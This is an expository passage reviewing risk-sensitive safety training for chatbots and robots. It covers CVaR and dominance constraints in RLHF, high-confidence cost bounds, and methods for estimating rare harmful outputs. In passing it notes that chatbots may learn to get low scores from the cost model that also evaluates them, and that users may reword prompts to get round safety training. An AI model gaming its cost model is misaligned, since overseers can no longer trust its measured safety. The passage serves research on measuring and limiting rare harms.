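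Removing negative values after averaging, rather than before, lets safe answers offset harmful ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) penalizes max{0, E[C] − d}, which is zero whenever the mean cost is within the budget d. For two answers with costs of −10 and 5 and a budget of zero, the penalty would be zero even though the second answer is over budget. Pandit and colleagues avoid most of this problem with a cost model that scores harm from 0 to 1, so a safe answer can offset little harm. They limit the mean because they expect a limit on every answer to make training brittle. Human evaluators preferred their chatbot in about 60% of comparisons, but it differed from its rivals in both the cost model and the penalty, so this result does not show which change helped.

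### A constraint on the whole distribution

Chittepu and colleagues, who propose spectral measures for language models, compare the full distribution of a chatbot's costs with that of the same chatbot before safety training. They named their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) after first-order stochastic dominance. In this sense, one policy is at least as safe as another if, for every cost level, its runs exceed that level no more often than the other's do. Anyone who prefers less harm will then like the first policy at least as much as the second, whatever their attitude to risk. The first policy's mean cost is also no higher, nor is its CVaR at any α.

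Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked. For example, the steady policy exceeds a cost of 5 more often than the gambling policy, but the gambling policy exceeds a cost of 100 more often, so neither dominates the other. A designer who used dominance to require that a new policy be at least as safe as the gambling policy would therefore exclude the steady policy.

RAD replaces this strict requirement with a number. Line up the answers of each chatbot from most to least costly, and let Q₀(u) and Q(u) be the costs at position u for the original and the new chatbot. The constraint is

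∫ w(u) × max{0, Q₀(u) − Q(u)} du ≥ κ, with u going from 0 to 1,

where the weights w(u) average 1 and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights treat all positions alike, while the CVaR version puts all the weight on the worst share of answers. To train the chatbot, the algorithm samples answers, sorts their costs and compares them with the original chatbot's sorted costs. It smooths this comparison so that it can calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the result.

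The constraint as written does not guarantee dominance, because it ignores every position at which the new chatbot is worse. Suppose the original chatbot follows the steady policy, the new one follows the gambling policy, and κ is 9. With equal weights, the gambling policy costs 10 less at 99% of positions, so it scores 9.9 and passes. It would still pass if its disaster cost 900,000. With all the weight on the worst tenth of runs, it scores 9 and passes, although its CVaR is 90 and the steady policy's is 10.

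Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the new chatbot is no worse at any position that has weight. They report that violations of this condition typically approach zero as training converges. A designer who wanted to enforce dominance could instead require the violations to be zero.

They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using three random seeds and the BeaverTails judgments. The original chatbot had a mean cost of about zero. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a mean budget of −10, so that both methods aimed for a similar improvement. Before safety training, 55% of answers were safe. Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. The table compares several versions of RAD with Safe RLHF:

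| RAD's weights | Safe answers | Mean cost relative to Safe RLHF | Weighted cost relative to Safe RLHF | HarmBench: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | −7.9 | −7.9 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| Worst 10% only (CVaR) | 97% | +12.5 | −56.6 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Exponential | 96% | −8.2 | −22.2 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| Power | 96% | +3.5 | −9.5 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| Near one quantile (VaR) | 88% | +66.1 | +3.0 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |

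Negative differences in cost favor RAD. The scale is arbitrary and depends on the weights, so the sizes of figures can be compared only when the weights are the same.

The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst tenth of answers. Choosing the steady policy over the gambling policy makes the same trade. The difference in mean cost was modest. Safe RLHF had reduced the original chatbot's mean cost by 138.5 on this scale, and the CVaR version reduced it by 126.8, about 8% less.

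The trade may have given up even less than that. Costs fell in the worst tenth of answers, so the other 90% must have raised the mean. More than 90% of answers were safe under both methods, so practically all of that 90% had negative costs. The CVaR version's ordinary answers had costs closer to zero, but still negative, whereas the steady policy does some harm in every run. But the CVaR version's answers got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model overall than Safe RLHF's.

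RAD with equal weights produced about the same share of safe answers as Safe RLHF, so RAD's different training algorithm does not seem to explain the gain. The gain probably comes from the extra weight on the tail, although the VaR version did worse and its results varied widely between seeds.

HarmBench is a set of adversarial prompts that were not used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers to these prompts and decided which was less harmful. The CVaR version won against Safe RLHF only 3.7 percentage points more often than it lost, and its win and loss rates each had a standard deviation of about 7 points between seeds, so the result does not establish that it was safer on these prompts. There is stronger evidence for the power version, which had a margin of almost 10 points and standard deviations below 3.

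The judge may also have been rating something broader than harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, found a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.13 for models trained to score the two separately. They suggest that GPT tends to combine the two into a single judgment of quality.

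That later paper also returns to an expected-cost limit. The simplest version of its method generates several answers and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost, so the chatbot needs no safety training. Mean cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the right λ. A CVaR limit would also require searching over the threshold η. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of helpfulness and safety in the paper's tests, which did not include RAD.

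### Confidence about the mean

A chatbot can appear to meet its budget because the sample of answers happened to be good. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, it requires

measured mean + K × measured standard deviation ≤ d.

The method then tests the finished chatbot on separate prompts and calculates an upper confidence limit for its mean cost. If this limit exceeds the budget, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot. The designer sets the maximum probability, for example 10%, of accepting a chatbot whose true mean cost is over budget.

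The training constraint resembles the penalty on standard deviation that expresses risk aversion, but K shrinks as the number of sampled answers grows. The final test also becomes less strict about spread with more data, because it protects against errors in estimating the mean and does not limit the tail. Suppose the budget is 10, the confidence level is 90% and the measured statistics match the true ones. After 1,000 runs, the upper limit for the gambling policy's mean is about 12.6, so the policy fails. After about 13,200 runs, the limit falls to 10 and the policy passes, although its disasters are as frequent and severe as before.

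HC-RLHF returned no unsafe chatbot in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 4%. HC-RLHF also met all five budgets, from 0 to −12, in single trials on Llama 3.2-3B, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that the measured mean is approximately normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble those in the test. The second assumption fails if people change their wording to get around the chatbot's safety training.

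### Choosing α when the chatbot is in use

Risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a chatbot to maximize the average score of the worst fraction α of its answers. Each value of α requires a separate chatbot. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single chatbot that receives α as an extra input, so a user can change α without retraining. A second network predicts the threshold η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for each prompt and α.

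In their main experiments, on a model with 70 million parameters, this chatbot nearly matched separately trained ones, even at values of α that it had not seen in training. The results for the separate chatbots show what tail training costs. Higher scores are better, and the last two columns give averages over the worst 20% and worst 80% of answers:

| Task | α in training | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
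|---|---|---|---|
| Write positive film reviews | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Write positive film reviews | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoid harmful answers | 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoid harmful answers | 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

On the film reviews, training with α = 0.1 greatly improved the average score of the worst answers and somewhat lowered the broader average, although scores varied widely between seeds. On the safety task, it improved both averages. The same happened on a task in which the chatbot had to avoid toxic text.

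These experiments do not test a CVaR limit, because they set no budget. On the safety task, the score measures only harmlessness, so the results do not show how much helpfulness would be lost by making the tail safer. The method also calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, which can miss a dangerous subset of prompts. Suppose a chatbot always gives an answer with a cost of 900 to 1% of prompts and never causes harm on the others. Its CVaR averaged over prompts is 9, the same as its mean cost. If it instead gave such an answer 1% of the time on every prompt, this average would be 90 at α = 0.1. The distribution over all answers is the same in both cases, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 90.

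Liu and colleagues do not give a rule for choosing α. They recommend that operators in high-stakes fields limit α to a tested range, because a user could otherwise raise it and make the chatbot less cautious.

### What a learned cost measures

A tail average is meaningful only if the costs reflect how severe the harm is, and comparisons between answers reveal little about severity. In the standard model of such comparisons, a cost difference of 2 means that people pick the higher-cost answer as more harmful with odds of e² to 1, or about 7 to 1. The difference therefore measures how reliably people agree on which answer is worse. If almost everyone finds one answer slightly worse than another, their costs can be as far apart as those of a rude answer and a deadly one. First-order dominance is less affected because it depends only on the order of costs, but the size of the improvement that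 RAD requires depends on their scale.

Costs for different prompts may not be comparable either. HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the cost of every answer to one prompt would fit the data equally well, but it could move those answers into the worst tenth overall. The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF limit such shifts by fixing the zero point.

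Cost models also misclassify answers. Pandit and colleagues asked for help with a scene in a novel in which a character picks a lock. The answer advised calling a locksmith, but Safe RLHF's cost model rated it as unsafe. They attribute this error to the model's sensitivity to keywords. They also point out that comparisons between answers can outweigh the safety labels. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so a safe answer can get a positive cost because the others are even safer. A cost model that Peng and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2-3B classified 86% of test answers correctly. With errors this frequent, a difference between 93% and 97% safe answers could partly reflect how well each chatbot had learned to get low scores from the cost model. This is most likely when the same cost model both trains and evaluates the chatbot, as in the main tests of RAD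 and RePO.

The chatbots in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and several gave unsafe answers about half the time before safety training. Reducing these frequent failures is a different task from preventing a rare disaster in a large model that is already safe on almost every prompt. The experiments also scored one answer at a time, so they did not test whether a tail limit works when a language model takes many actions in a row and an early mistake can make later ones more harmful.

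## How much data a tail estimate needs

A tail limit is only useful if someone can tell whether a policy meets it. Suppose a designer tests the gambling policy in 100 runs and estimates its CVaR at α = 0.1 by averaging the ten highest costs. With probability 37%, none of the runs is a disaster, and the designer estimates both the mean and the CVaR as 0. The steady policy scores 10 on both, so it looks worse. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one disaster, which gives the correct CVaR of 90, while two disasters give an estimate of 180.

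The mean is as hard to measure as CVaR here, because both estimates are proportional to the number of disasters and so have the same percentage error. This weakens the argument that designers should limit the mean because tails are hard to measure. The argument is stronger when ordinary runs also have costs, because every run then adds information about the mean, while CVaR still depends on the worst few runs.

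### Tests without a disaster

If each run independently ends in disaster with probability p, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n runs with no disaster, we can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out only rates above 3%, three times the gambling policy's rate.

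| Test runs | Chance that the gambling policy has no disaster | Disaster rate ruled out by a clean test | Standard deviation of estimated CVaR (true value 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | above 3% | 90 |
| 300 | 5% | above 1% | 52 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | above 0.3% | 28 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | above 0.03% | 9 |

For a one-in-a-million harm, the rule requires three million runs without the harm, which would take a robot that does 1,000 runs a day more than eight years. To be likely to pass, the robot would also need a true rate well below one in a million, because at exactly that rate it has a 95% chance of causing the harm at least once during the test. Even at one in ten million, it would fail about a quarter of the time.

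Runs with zero cost can bound how often disasters happen, but not how severe they are, so a bound on CVaR also needs a maximum cost. In the speeding tasks, no run can cost more than 1,000. After 100 runs with zero cost, the chance of a nonzero cost could still be about 0.03 at 95% confidence. The CVaR at α = 0.1 could then be as high as 0.03 × 1,000/0.1 = 300, twelve times the budget of 25. Bringing this bound down to 25 takes about 1,200 zero-cost runs. Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy in 100 runs, so their tail figure for each policy is the average of its ten worst runs, and most of their results come from three trained policies. The tail costs of zero they report for some running policies are encouraging, but 100 zero-cost runs cannot establish with 95% confidence that a policy meets the tail limit.

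### Smaller shares and noisier estimates

A CVaR estimate from N runs averages only the worst αN. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* shows that, under some technical assumptions, the estimate's variance divided by the square of the true value is proportional to 1/(αN). The same is true of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. Reducing α from 10% to 1% therefore requires ten times as many runs for the same relative precision. In a batch of 400 runs, the worst 5% is 20 runs, the worst 1% is four, and the worst 0.1% is less than one. The update also weights each of these runs in proportion to 1/α, so a single unlucky run can dominate the update. The paper's method, Canary, avoids this growth in noise only if costs are often nonzero.

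### Choosing the policy that looks best

Designers usually train several policies and keep the one with the best test result, which makes estimation errors worse. Suppose a designer tests nine gambling policies and the steady policy in 100 runs each, then picks the one with the lowest estimated CVaR. The steady policy always scores 10. A gambling policy scores 0 if it has no disaster in its 100 runs and at least 90 otherwise. The chance that at least one of the nine has no disaster is 1 − 0.634⁹, or about 98%, so the designer almost always picks a gambling policy, even though CVaR is the right measure for avoiding such policies.

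Testing the chosen policy on new runs removes the selection bias from its CVaR estimate, since those runs played no part in the choice. But 100 new runs would still miss the problem 37% of the time because they would include no disasters. With 1,000 runs per candidate, a gambling policy scores below 10 only if it has at most one disaster, and the chance of choosing a gambling policy in the first place falls to about 0.4%.

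Selection also happens within a single training run. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) tested its agents after every ten updates and kept the version with the best CVaR. In a task with 500 updates, this means choosing the best of about 50 noisy scores.

### Training only on the worst runs

Greenberg and colleagues mainly identify a different problem, which they call "blindness to success". Like GuardedMaze, their maze has a short path that may be guarded and a long, safe one. An agent gains 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The guard is present in 20% of runs and takes an average of 32 points from an agent that passes. The short path has a better average score but a worse CVaR at α = 0.05.

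A standard CVaR method learned neither path reliably. The agent took the long path in up to half of the runs in a training batch, but the method learned only from the worst 5% of runs, which never included one on the long path. In most updates, the worst runs were those where the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal. These runs all scored −32, so comparing them could not show which actions were better, and learning stopped. Larger batches do not help. If a quarter of runs share the worst score and each batch has 400 runs, the chance that learning restarts within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

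The remedy has two parts. Training starts with α = 1, so the agent learns from all runs, and α falls gradually to its target over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, the simulator produces difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur, such as a guard who is present more often and charges more. The agent learned the long path only when both parts were used. With only the gradual change in α, it learned the short path, and with only the harder conditions, it still failed to discover the long one.

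In a second task, a simulated car had to follow an erratic driver who braked hard in about 4% of runs. The combined method reduced the CVaR cost at α = 0.01 by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than an agent trained only on average cost. So a poor result from a CVaR method may be a failure of training, even when a policy with a safe tail exists.

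### Making rare events common

Oversampling dangerous conditions can also reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose the gambling policy's disasters happen exactly when the floor is wet, which is in 1% of runs. A designer can make the simulated floor wet in half of the runs and correct for this by giving each wet run a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A test of 100 runs then estimates the disaster rate as precisely as about 9,900 ordinary runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this technique, called importance sampling, for generated text.

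But the designer has to know that wet floors are the danger. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) point out in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* that in complex systems nobody may know which conditions to make more common.

Rare failures matter for chatbots because they handle so many messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate such probabilities without changing the model. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the failure. It then copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some in crowded groups, adjusting the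 answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor.

The gain in precision was modest. In the main test, a small story-writing model produced about 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best version of the method was as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.16 times as many. Over 40 repetitions, its estimates averaged 1.29 per 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2.00, so a single estimate is unreliable. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the true value would take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8 million for ordinary sampling. The method was less efficient than ordinary sampling when it grouped answers only by how toxic they already were.

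In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often small models would produce a particular token, for even rarer events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the token often found none and estimated zero, the same error as in a short test of the gambling policy. Their method works on the model's internal activations and divides the event into stages, much as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six stages with a 10% chance each. It was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted for much more, as they might in a safety audit.

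### Extrapolating from bad runs to worse ones

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate harms more severe than any in the data. For many distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If a share s of runs exceeds u and α is smaller than s, then for ξ below 1 and not equal to zero,

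CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + ((s/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

When ξ = 0, this becomes u + σ[1 + ln(s/α)]. Suppose 5% of runs cost more than 100, and those runs exceed 100 by an average of 20. At α = 0.001, the estimated CVaR is about 198 if ξ = 0 and 309 if ξ = 0.4. The designer has to estimate ξ from the same 5% of runs.

Lowering the threshold leaves more runs to fit but may make the approximation worse. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) identifies two sources of error: the fitted distribution differs from the true tail, and the estimates of its parameters are biased. In *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, Troop, Godin and Yu (2019) found that, for some distributions, fitting the tail was more accurate than averaging the worst observations.

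Davar and colleagues used this approach to train agents, and *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended it to neural networks. Its agent hedges a financial option and minimizes CVaR at α = 0.001. In ordinary simulated markets, agents trained with the fitted tail and with the usual CVaR estimate performed almost identically. In 3,000 simulations of the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the fitted tail reduced the mean hedging error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest from 114 to 84. This does not show that the fitted tail lowers CVaR overall, and in a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods reached similar CVaRs after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data.

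A fitted tail is still safer than assuming normal costs. In one test of Canary, a normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation gave a probability of about one in a billion of exceeding the cost limit. The measured rate was about two million times higher.

However, this approach needs moderately bad runs that resemble the worst ones, and the gambling policy produces none. Every run has zero cost until a disaster happens, so until then there are no bad runs to fit.

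In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) obtained such intermediate data from a chatbot by measuring the probability of a harmful answer to each query. This probability can be informative even if the chatbot never gives a harmful answer during the test. They extrapolated from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but not to show that a chatbot meets a strict limit. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that fails if users adapt their attacks.

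### Chance and ignorance

More simulator runs give a more precise estimate of what happens in the simulator, but they do not show whether the simulator matches the real environment. The navigation robot that collided in 1.7% of simulated runs collided in 8.0% of trials in a real laboratory. Researchers call the randomness of outcomes in a known environment aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance about the environment epistemic uncertainty. A CVaR calculated from recorded runs covers only aleatoric uncertainty.

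*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists sensor noise, model errors, outside disturbances and incomplete observations as problems that designers of safety constraints often neglect. Some of these problems are due to chance and others to lack of knowledge, and a CVaR limit can cover part of the second kind too. At α = 0.1, it is equivalent to limiting the highest mean cost that could result if outcomes were up to ten times as likely as estimated. This margin is larger than the fivefold increase in the robot's collisions. But it doesn't help after 100 runs of the gambling policy without a disaster, because the disaster's estimated probability is then zero, and multiplying it by ten still gives zero.

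Comparing several models can reveal some of what the designer does not know. Suppose three simulators put the probability of the gambling policy's disaster at 0.5%, 1% and 4.5%. Pooling equal numbers of runs from each gives a probability of 2% and a CVaR of 180 at α = 0.1, twice the middle simulator's figure. *BCPPO* penalizes disagreement between cost critics and cites work by Stachowicz and Levine that covers both kinds of uncertainty by applying CVaR across a group of critics. Disagreement can show where data are thin, but models trained on the same data can all miss the same danger, so their agreement does not prove safety.

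No statistic can detect harm that the cost function leaves out. If the cost counts only speeding, a robot that knocks people over at low speed has a cost of zero, however many runs the designer records. Günster and colleagues note that long-term safety requirements can be hard to foresee.

Keeping the recorded runs helps if someone notices the omission later. Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the same samples. The better versions of their method gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely sampled the newly included stories.
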